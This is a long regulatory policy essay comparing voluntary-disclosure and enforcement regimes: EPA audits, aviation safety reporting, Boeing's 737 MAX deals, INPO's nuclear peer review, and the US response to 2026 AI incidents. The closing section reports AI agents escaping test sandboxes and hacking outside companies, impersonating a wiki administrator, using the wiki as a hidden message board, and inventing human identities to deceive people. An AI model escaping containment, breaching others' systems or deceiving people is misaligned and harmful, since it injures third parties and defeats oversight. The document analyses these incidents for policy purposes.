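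Enforcement around the policy has become friendlier to companies. According to D'Angelo and Green (2025), in *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, the agency appears to favor voluntary disclosure and help with compliance over a more adversarial approach. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* calls this a "sea change" and suggests that companies in Tennessee disclose violations while it lasts.

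Firms that expect a harsher regulator later may well hurry to take that advice. But if the friendlier approach also means fewer inspections, other firms have less reason to confess. In the worked example, if the chance of detection falls from 10 percent to 4 percent, staying silent costs a firm $2 million on average, so it will no longer pay $4.9 million to report. EPA's count of 28,000 facilities ends in 2020, so we can't tell from it which effect is stronger.

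## Protected incident reports in aviation, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The EPA's discounts go to companies and leave the manager who has to sign a disclosure with little protection. For fifty years, American aviation has had a scheme that protects individuals. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and cabin crew can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), usually won't fine them or suspend their licenses. The FAA has also trusted airlines and aircraft makers to report on themselves, and both Southwest Airlines and Boeing abused that trust.

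### Why pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA flight approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

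The FAA started an incident reporting program in May 1975 and offered to waive discipline for most people who used it. Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that pilots and others had misgivings about reporting to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to discipline anyone, to collect the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

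The name of the person reporting appears only on a strip at the top of the form. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. The staff then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They delete the names of people and companies from the text and eventually destroy the original. After that, only the reporter can prove who filed the report. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, the pilot who reported it can produce the strip and claim protection.

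### What the immunity covers

Reynard, who directed ASRS, distinguishes two kinds of immunity. Use immunity means the FAA can't use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against anyone. Transactional immunity means the person who reported escapes the penalty even if the FAA proves the violation from other evidence. Reynard thinks a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

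The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the conditions for avoiding a penalty. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime or an accident or shown that the person lacks the competence to do the job. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years. The person must also have sent a report of the violation within 10 days of when it happened, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

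The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension because it regards the report as a sign of "a constructive attitude". This is close to reintegrative enforcement, since the agency condemns the act but lets the pilot keep flying. The finding also counts toward the five-year condition, so a pilot can report as often as they like but may not qualify for another waiver during that period.

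NASA doesn't remove names from reports of crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board, with copies to the FAA. Pilots who report their own crimes or accidents can therefore give investigators evidence against themselves.

The FAA narrowed the waiver in 1979 after a long controversy. Reynard believes keeping the original terms would eventually have ended the program. People kept reporting under the narrower terms. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Some of that growth came from online filing and from airlines forwarding reports that their employees had made to company programs.

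### A hundred thousand reports a year

NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total since 1976 at more than 2.3 million. Pilots filed 69 percent of the reports NASA received in February 2026, and mechanics filed 3 percent.

The reports are unusually candid. Reynard wrote that people admitted to human error in more than 70 percent of the first 297,000 reports. The nursing home, workplace and pollution studies offer no comparable evidence that people will describe their own failures to a government body. But we can't tell from this figure how many would have reported without immunity. The FAA also warns that some people file mainly to reduce the consequences of a violation, which is how a safe harbor is meant to attract reports.

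Some reports lead directly to fixes. After one about confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on a closed stretch of pavement. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that showed a holding pattern in the wrong direction. NASA also says that ASRS contributed to the 1981 rule against nonessential cockpit activity during critical stages of flight, and to the system that warns pilots of an impending collision. NASA has an interest in the program's reputation, and others also worked on these changes.

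Nobody has measured how many accidents ASRS has prevented. NASA calls the number "unknowable", and Reynard notes that one can't document what didn't happen. Prevented accidents can't be inferred from the number of reports either. That number fell 39 percent between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic reduced air traffic. The FAA advises against using the reports to identify trends, because most are unverified and many people who see an incident never file. Reports can also be inaccurate, since even experienced pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

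A proper test would compare similar airlines with and without ASRS, but the whole country adopted it at once, and aircraft and training were improving at the same time. The case that it improved safety therefore rests on individual repairs and on the plausible idea that people fix more hazards when they hear about more of them. Railroads have copied the system, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends adverse event reporting for AI.

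### Overdue inspections at Southwest Airlines

Airlines can report their own violations under a separate scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. The FAA sends a company a letter instead of fining it if the company reports an inadvertent violation, stops it immediately and carries out a repair plan the FAA accepts. The airline makes the disclosure to the FAA office that oversees it, without an intermediary like NASA.

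In March 2007, Southwest told its FAA office that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. By the FAA's later count, those planes had made 59,791 flights while the inspections were overdue. Southwest should have grounded them until mechanics had checked them. Instead, it flew them 1,451 more times over about nine days. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance knew this and accepted the disclosure anyway, as if the violation had ended. Mechanics eventually found cracks in six of the planes.

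Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, objected. Boutris had already complained about Southwest's maintenance records. After an anonymous complaint about him, managers stopped him from overseeing the airline while they investigated it. Peters later told Congress that a manager had warned him not to risk his career and his wife's. The two men took their case to the federal office that handles whistleblower complaints and testified before a House committee in April 2008. The Transportation Department's inspector general told the same committee that the FAA office had become too collaborative with the airline. Southwest's compliance manager had once been an inspector under the supervisor who accepted the disclosure.

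The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in March 2008, almost a year after the disclosure, and settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The settlement came to about $122 for each flight with an overdue inspection. Under its terms, the penalty would double if Southwest failed to make the safety improvements it had promised.

For a few weeks, the FAA was much stricter with all airlines. It audited other airlines' compliance with similar orders, and American Airlines canceled more than 3,000 flights in April 2008 to recheck wiring. The agency later barred airlines from having recently departed inspectors represent them before the FAA offices where they had worked.

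The disclosure program rightly required the airline to stop the violation. But the official who decided whether Southwest had stopped was on friendly terms with the airline and could close the case without anyone outside the office checking. At considerable risk to themselves, Boutris and Peters did the job that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give a public-interest group. In 2004, GAO had urged the FAA to evaluate both its penalties and the programs that let companies avoid them by reporting their own violations.

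### The FAA's turn toward correction

The scandal turned the FAA against cooperation only briefly. In June 2015, an FAA order (2015) set the goal of returning violators to compliance by the most effective means and preventing a recurrence. A few months later, the FAA (2015) explained that it didn't want operators to hide honest mistakes for fear of punishment, but it promised zero tolerance for intentional violations.

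The new policy let inspectors use a compliance action instead of a penalty. The FAA's *Compliance Program* gives counseling, extra training and on-the-spot corrections as examples, for violations with causes such as simple mistakes and flawed procedures. A compliance action includes no finding of violation, so it expresses less formal disapproval than the ASRS waiver does. If the inspector also says little about what went wrong, the action becomes tolerant enforcement.

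Inspectors adopted the new policy quickly. Werfelman (2018), in *Philosophizing About Compliance*, reports 15,000 compliance actions in about three years and a sharp drop in enforcement actions. According to Aviation Week's *FAA To Enhance Compliance Program Management, Analysis*, the FAA cited this shift as evidence that the program was working, but it shows only that inspectors were following the policy. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2020) called for the FAA to evaluate the change, 16 years after GAO made a similar request about the older programs.

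The FAA had also said in 2015 that a cooperative industry group had cut the risk in commercial aviation by 83 percent over 10 years. That improvement came before the new policy and coincided with better cockpit warning equipment, so it is weak evidence of what happens when inspectors stop issuing fines.

There were also warning signs. Engine shutdowns and aborted takeoffs at Allegiant Air led members of Congress to request an audit of the FAA's oversight of the airline. After Southwest bought 88 used aircraft, auditors had to ask the FAA to make sure the planes met American standards. The auditors also told the FAA to stop airlines and inspectors from treating a company's safety management system as a substitute for following the rules.

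The policy may not last. Sean Duffy, the new transportation secretary, said that pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licenses, and Aviation Week's *Point Of Law* then asked whether the FAA would reverse the policy.

### How Boeing helped certify its own aircraft

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Under the arrangement it made with Boeing in 2009, these employees reported to Boeing managers. By the time of the 737 MAX, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 of them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

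Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of its competing jet, and in 2011 Boeing hurried to respond with an updated 737, the MAX, instead of a new design. Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training for the MAX, and promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required that training.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS to operate only in rare high-speed maneuvers, but later extended it to much lower speeds, including those just after takeoff, and let it move the tail farther. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger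 it repeatedly.

The FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed knew about the original version of MCAS. According to the criminal charge, two Boeing employees learned about the extension and misled the group about it. The group approved training on a computer or tablet and left MCAS out of its report. Pilots' manuals also omitted it.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. MCAS had repeatedly forced the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing and the FAA then reminded pilots how to handle such a failure, while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the planes keep flying. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. Regulators around the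 world grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months.

In 2017, Boeing engineers also found that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes. The company planned to fix it in a later software update and didn't tell the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

### The 2021 agreement

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and immediately suspended the case through a deferred prosecution agreement. Such an agreement is a formal version of the reintegrative bargain. The company admits the facts, and prosecutors promise to drop the charge if it keeps its commitments for a set period. If it breaks them, prosecutors can take the case to trial and use its admissions.

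Boeing agreed to a package of about $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion for airlines that had bought the MAX, $500 million for the families of people who died and a criminal fine of $243.6 million. Boeing had already set aside the money for the airlines. The fine matched prosecutors' estimate of what the company had saved by avoiding simulator training. Since Boeing might have escaped detection, a fine that only equaled those savings was too small to deter on its own.

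But the fine was a small part of what the crashes cost Boeing, since the grounding alone cost around $20 billion. A larger fine might have made little difference to employees who didn't expect anyone to die, because the prospect of losing $20 billion hadn't deterred them.

The agreement lasted three years and required Boeing to improve its program for preventing fraud. Prosecutors didn't appoint an outside monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. Prosecutors justified that decision partly by saying that the misconduct hadn't been pervasive and that senior managers hadn't facilitated it.

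The victims' families asked a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, to set the agreement aside. He ruled in 2023 that the Justice Department had violated their right to be consulted, but that he had no authority to review or change the terms. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the department told a representative of the families in 2020 that Boeing wasn't under criminal investigation, although it was. The department later blamed this on an internal miscommunication.

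### The breach and what followed

On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Boeing could find no record of workers removing and reinstalling the panel.

In May 2024, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to put in place and enforce an adequate program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing said it had kept its commitments. That July, it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and accept an independent monitor for three years.

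Judge O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. He objected that diversity would be a factor in choosing the monitor, and that the court would have too little say in that choice and in enforcing the monitor's recommendations. In May 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea deal (rejected) | 2025 agreement |
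|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
| New criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| New money for families | $500 million | For the judge to decide | $444.5 million |
| Required spending on safety and compliance | No fixed sum | $455 million | $455 million |
| Outside oversight | None | Independent monitor | Consultant chosen by Boeing |

The three new sums in the 2025 agreement add up to the $1.1 billion that Fortune (2025) reported when Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November. A lawyer for some of the families writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the judge thought the agreement wasn't consistent with the public interest but found no legal basis for blocking it. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the families in March 2026, holding that it had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. In May, the court refused to rehear the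 case (Curley, 2026). Prosecutors can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

A judge can reject a guilty plea but has almost no control over a prosecutor's decision not to prosecute. Judge O'Connor refused the plea deal because he thought its oversight terms were flawed, which led to a non-prosecution deal that had weaker oversight and that he couldn't reject.

There are reasons to defend the outcome. Prosecutors might have lost at trial, since a Texas jury had acquitted Boeing's former chief technical pilot in 2022 of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers never told him the system had changed. The families were also divided over the 2025 proposal. And a conviction might have put Boeing's military contracts at risk, which would have hurt many people who had nothing to do with MCAS.

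Still, the case is discouraging for anyone hoping to use such agreements under responsive regulation. Prosecutors tried to escalate after the breach, and the plea deal would have brought a conviction and a monitor. Boeing ended up with neither, and its second fine was the same size as the first. Other large companies may conclude that breaking a deferred prosecution agreement leads to another negotiated agreement. A regulator could reduce this risk by writing the consequences of a breach into the original deal, as the FAA did when it threatened to double Southwest's penalty.

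### Honest mistakes and commercial decisions

After the Lion Air crash, when Boeing first told airlines about MCAS, pilots filed at least five ASRS reports raising concerns about the MAX's automation or its manual. One captain called the manual almost criminally insufficient. ASRS worked as designed, but pilots could describe only what they saw in the cockpit. NASA's analysts aren't allowed to investigate, so they couldn't ask Boeing what its engineers knew.

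A Boeing engineer could have filed a report too, since the FAA accepts them from anyone. But immunity from FAA penalties does little for an engineer who mainly fears being fired. Pilots who report a wrong turn have usually gained nothing from the mistake and may have been in danger themselves, and the report does their airline little harm. An engineer who told the FAA about MCAS might have made it impossible for Boeing to keep the promise it was using to sell the plane.

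Airlines have tried to use some of NASA's approach internally. The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* counts 767 employee reporting programs at 262 airlines and other operators. Each program includes the FAA and usually a union, and resolves problems through correction instead of discipline. NASA's *ASRS* warns that a company running its own system may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. Including a union probably reduces that risk, because the union has its own reasons to object.

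In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS to the FAA and to get its approval for the employees they choose to certify aircraft. It also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' workers. These changes address the secrecy around MCAS more directly than a fine does. They would help less with the missing bolts, because the people who could have reported the problem may not have known about it.

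After the Alaska Airlines accident, the FAA sent more inspectors to Boeing's factories and capped MAX production at 38 jets a month. It raised the cap to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. The cap gave Boeing a commercial reason to fix its factories, and the FAA's own inspectors, rather than Boeing, decided when the company had done enough.

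## Peer pressure among nuclear plant operators after Three Mile Island

A failure at one American nuclear utility could hurt the others, whereas Airbus could keep selling its own jets when regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and nuclear development stalled across the country. By the end of the year, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that evaluates its members' plants and grades them in private. It works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down.

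### Why one accident threatened every utility

The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. The commission thought meeting the government's requirements wasn't enough (GAO, 1991). The utilities also had a selfish reason to act, because people who had watched one company lose control of a reactor were unlikely to trust the others.

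Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed history of INPO, calls the result communitarian regulation. Officials said that before the accident each utility behaved like "an island unto itself". The Price-Anderson Act, which limits liability for nuclear accidents, also tied the companies together. As the blogger Jack Devanney points out, it in effect made reactor owners insure one another.

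Suppose an accident would cost the plant's owner $10 billion and each of 25 other utilities $1 billion. A repair that lowers the chance of an accident by 1 in 1,000 is worth $10 million to the owner and $25 million to the others combined. If the repair costs $20 million, a self-interested owner will skip it, although the industry as a whole would gain. But no other utility would spend more than $1 million to persuade the owner, so they need an organization to apply pressure for all of them.

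Shared fate can also discourage openness. If a scandal at one plant hurts every utility, the utilities have a common interest in preventing accidents, but also in keeping near misses from the public.

### How INPO grades a plant

The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes INPO as it worked in about 2010, when the commission was considering it as a model for offshore drilling. INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest worked at other utilities and joined for that one visit. The team spent two weeks analyzing the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two reviewing its findings. It also watched operators in simulator exercises. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want managers to focus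 only on ticking boxes.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. About 40 percent got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the 26 utilities' chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the conference dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Michael Morris, the chairman of one large utility, told Claims Journal (2010), "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

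The utilities' mutual insurer, which could read the grades at INPO's office, also charged less to insure sites with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight, and none had ever tried.

INPO now also monitors plants between visits. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), staff can compare the reactors at one site, and executives can compare their plants with the rest of the industry.

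### Disapproval from people who matter

The private meeting shames in Braithwaite's sense, because it exposes an executive to the disapproval of people whose respect he or she wants. The Oil Spill Commission writes, however, that the meeting isn't intended to shame anyone. The executives also depend on one another, a condition Braithwaite called interdependency. Because they all run nuclear plants, none of them can easily dismiss the others' criticism as the ignorance of outsiders.

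A struggling plant can also regain its standing. Other utilities may lend it staff, and its grade can rise at the next evaluation. For a plant that has fully recovered, the dinner is something like a ritual of reintegration. A low grade might still stigmatize an executive if colleagues sneered instead of helping. The evidence that colleagues help comes mostly from executives' own accounts and is weaker than Makkai and Braithwaite's comparison of nursing homes.

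### Peach Bottom

INPO's disapproval had little effect on Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin (1988), then forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance at the plant was declining and warned the company's top executives about low standards and weak accountability. A year later, they gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and INPO sent another letter because the executives had been so defensive about the results. In late 1986, INPO improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4, though the evaluators still had 23 findings, compared with 25 in 1985 and 26 in 1984.

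The NRC had no more success in these years. According to its records, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for operators' errors. That November, the NRC's chairman met privately with the company's chief executive.

The company also hired six General Electric engineers to work with the operators on each shift and make them more professional. The engineers told managers how the operators were behaving, and when that didn't help, they told the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received a report on March 24, 1987, that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later, it ordered the company to shut down the one reactor that was still running. Witnesses told company investigators that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. Operators had also played video games and held rubber band fights there.

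The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's chronology and the NRC's notice suggest that the engineers did. INPO had complained for years about supervision and attitudes at the plant, yet it raised the plant's grade less than five months before the shutdown. A two-week visit could miss operators sleeping on shift, because they can stay awake while evaluators are there.

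In August 1987, after the shutdown, INPO's Pate bypassed the company's executives and told the board committee that the company's recovery plan wouldn't produce lasting change, because it blamed the operators and left corporate management much as it was. When an INPO team presented more problems in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when the company had just reorganized. In a January letter, Pate wrote that the company had made scapegoats of its operators while holding nobody at headquarters accountable. INPO also asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

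### Peer pressure without a regulator

The shutdown cost Philadelphia Electric about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The NRC also fined 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each and didn't let the plant restart until 1989.

INPO's message had hardly changed since 1984. By the time the board listened, the company was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to reopen. INPO had supplied the persuasion at the base of the enforcement pyramid, but only the NRC could use the sanctions at the top. The Oil Spill Commission says a grade of 5 triggers a shutdown, but Peach Bottom got a 5 after the December 1985 evaluation and was still running in March 1987.

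Insurance didn't stop the plant either. In November 1984, the company had told INPO to send its insurer every evaluation report, so the insurer should have known about the problems. An insurer can charge more for a badly run plant, but the owner can pay and carry on. The White House accord among AI companies could have the same weakness if no agency can stop a company that ignores its peers.

INPO pressed for deeper changes than the company had offered. Pate thought the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without addressing the main problem. But the NRC's chairman rejected the company's account at a public meeting in September 1987 and said that its corporate management was part of the problem. We therefore can't tell how much INPO's intervention added to the NRC's pressure.

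Pate also argued that the recovery plan relied too heavily on monitors from outside the normal chain of command, and that the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right that the operators resented the engineers, but the engineers found what INPO's evaluators had missed. An organization run by plant managers may undervalue people who report on managers, which is a reason to give outsiders a role, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

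### A hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

INPO and the NRC both misjudged Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found a pineapple-sized hole in the steel lid of its reactor. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes, probably for several years, and corroded six inches of steel. Only a lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressure, and it had begun to bulge. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

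INPO had given Davis-Besse a 1, which the professor Andrew Kadak called proof that INPO's evaluations were ineffective (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Davis Besse Assignment*). The NRC considered the operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer and so inspected it less and asked fewer questions. NRC inspectors had seen signs of leaks and corrosion but didn't realize how serious they were. A month after workers found the hole, the NRC held a public meeting near the plant to present its ratings for the previous year, which placed Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2011).

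An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable. Its *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* explains that the industry and the agency had considered this kind of corrosion in 1993 and decided that inspectors would notice a leak in time. The NRC hadn't independently checked several of the assumptions behind that conclusion. Peer review offers little protection against a mistake like this, because the reviewers come from companies that believe the same thing.

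FirstEnergy also gave the NRC false information. In 2001, after another plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked operators of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Inspecting the tubes meant shutting down the plant, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it stopped for refueling at the end of March. The NRC drafted a shutdown order, then accepted a compromise date in mid-February. The Department of Justice later charged three people with lying about how thoroughly engineers had inspected the lid in earlier years. Two of them allegedly gave the NRC photographs with misleading captions.

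The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history (NRC, 2006). FirstEnergy also paid $28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, the same kind of agreement prosecutors later used with Boeing. The company admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to keep the plant open, and it agreed not to pass the cost on to customers, according to EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC*.

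By comparison, Kadak put the company's total cost at between $600 million and more than $1 billion, and the plant stayed closed for two years. FirstEnergy had gained less than seven weeks of operation by misleading the NRC. As at Boeing, the prospect of a huge loss hadn't made the staff candid.

### Keeping the grades secret

The case for secrecy is that executives will admit more to their peers, and evaluators can be blunter, if reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers can't listen. INPO also removes a plant's name before sharing its lessons with other plants, much as NASA does with pilots' reports. INPO tells the regulator more than it tells the public. The Oil Spill Commission reports that INPO meets formally with the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

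But people who lived near Peach Bottom had no way to know that it had received INPO's lowest grade. In September 1987, after the plant had closed, an INPO spokeswoman still wouldn't discuss the findings or say whether INPO had shared them with the NRC. Pate's letter became public through a freedom of information request, which was possible only because the company had sent the letter to a government agency.

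INPO's secrecy prevents outsiders from finding out how often its grades are wrong. Publishing them wouldn't have revealed the hole at Davis-Besse, since the NRC's public ratings were just as wrong. But if INPO released its grades after, say, ten years, researchers could test whether plants graded 1 had fewer serious problems than plants graded 3, and few current managers would be embarrassed. This would also help answer the Union of Concerned Scientists' worry that INPO can't be impartial because the industry funds it.

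### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 percent by 2010, with far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, describes a 1998 MIT modeling study that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

Every utility joined INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it to compare. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* says the accident also led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to the protest movements against nuclear plants. Utilities had a commercial reason to improve too. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

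Running time is also a poor measure of safety, because a plant that postpones an inspection runs longer. A drop in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, since something usually has to go wrong to cause one, but shutdown counts wouldn't reveal slow corrosion like that at Davis-Besse. INPO probably helped, if only by spreading lessons between companies that had once kept to themselves, but how much it helped compared with the NRC is unknown.

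### Companies with less to lose

The argument from shared fate is weaker for companies that don't yet have a plant to lose. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a federal pilot program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. Several others said they might join, and INPO was in talks with many more reactor developers outside the pilot.

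The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Peach Bottom is a reason to doubt that argument. INPO spent more than two years telling Philadelphia Electric what was wrong with the plant, but the company made no lasting improvement until the NRC closed it.

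## The AI security incidents of 2026 and the federal response in the United States

The NRC could close Peach Bottom because nobody can run a reactor without its license, but no federal agency licenses frontier AI developers. After several developers revealed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, the government responded in two different ways. On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with leaders of six companies. The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with other AI companies.

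### How the incidents came out

OpenAI's case came first. In July, the company wrote in a blog post that an AI agent, a program that uses AI models to carry out tasks on its own, had escaped during a security test. Developers run such tests in a confined environment to keep them away from the wider internet. According to Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, the agent got out and tried to hack into Hugging Face, a startup that hosts open-source models and datasets. It succeeded, since OpenAI said that the startup's infrastructure had suffered a breach, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) report in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

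OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, released its own investigation the same day. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from test environments.

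Anthropic began disclosing its own incidents on July 30, about a week after OpenAI's post. The timing suggests that OpenAI's case prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. By September 9, it had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Google followed in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

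One case came from a government body. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models, reported that agents in one of its evaluations had invented human identities and used them to deceive people. In early September, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while they worked on tasks. Some of them had started posting under the name of one of the wiki's administrators on May 26. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for many months without disclosing it. Outside researchers have identified several incidents that allegedly involved OpenAI's agents, probably including this one.

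### What federal law required

Federal law gave the companies little guidance on when to disclose dangerous model behavior. Merken and Scarcella explain that the United States has no general rule requiring AI developers to do so. A company's duty to disclose usually depends on what damage the behavior has done.

A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means important to investors. This rule probably had little effect here, because Anthropic was still preparing to go public in September and a company as large as Google could plausibly decide that a failed test didn't matter to its investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add duties in fields such as healthcare and finance. California's new law on large AI developers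 has its own requirements.

Suppose Larkfield is privately owned, and its agent escapes from a test, spends two hours inside a furniture maker's network and leaves without copying anything. Larkfield may have no clear duty to tell the public, even though the same agent might get into a hospital's network next time. In aviation, this would count as a near miss, and NASA has collected reports of near misses for fifty years.

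Congress has considered closing the gap. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor described it as a way to "sound the alarm" early. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that a developer is taking reasonable precautions. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation.

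The administration also had a voluntary framework for testing new models that asks companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials finalized it in August but hadn't published it by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Previews might also come too late to prevent incidents like these, because a model can escape during the developer's own tests, before the government receives it.

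### The White House accord

The accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", has four parts (Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the full list). Technical controls are meant to track what a model can do and whether it behaves as its designers intended, and to keep it from hacking into other systems. Employees monitor the models and have enough authority to act. An independent auditor checks whether the controls work, and a committee of the company's board reviews the auditor's reports.

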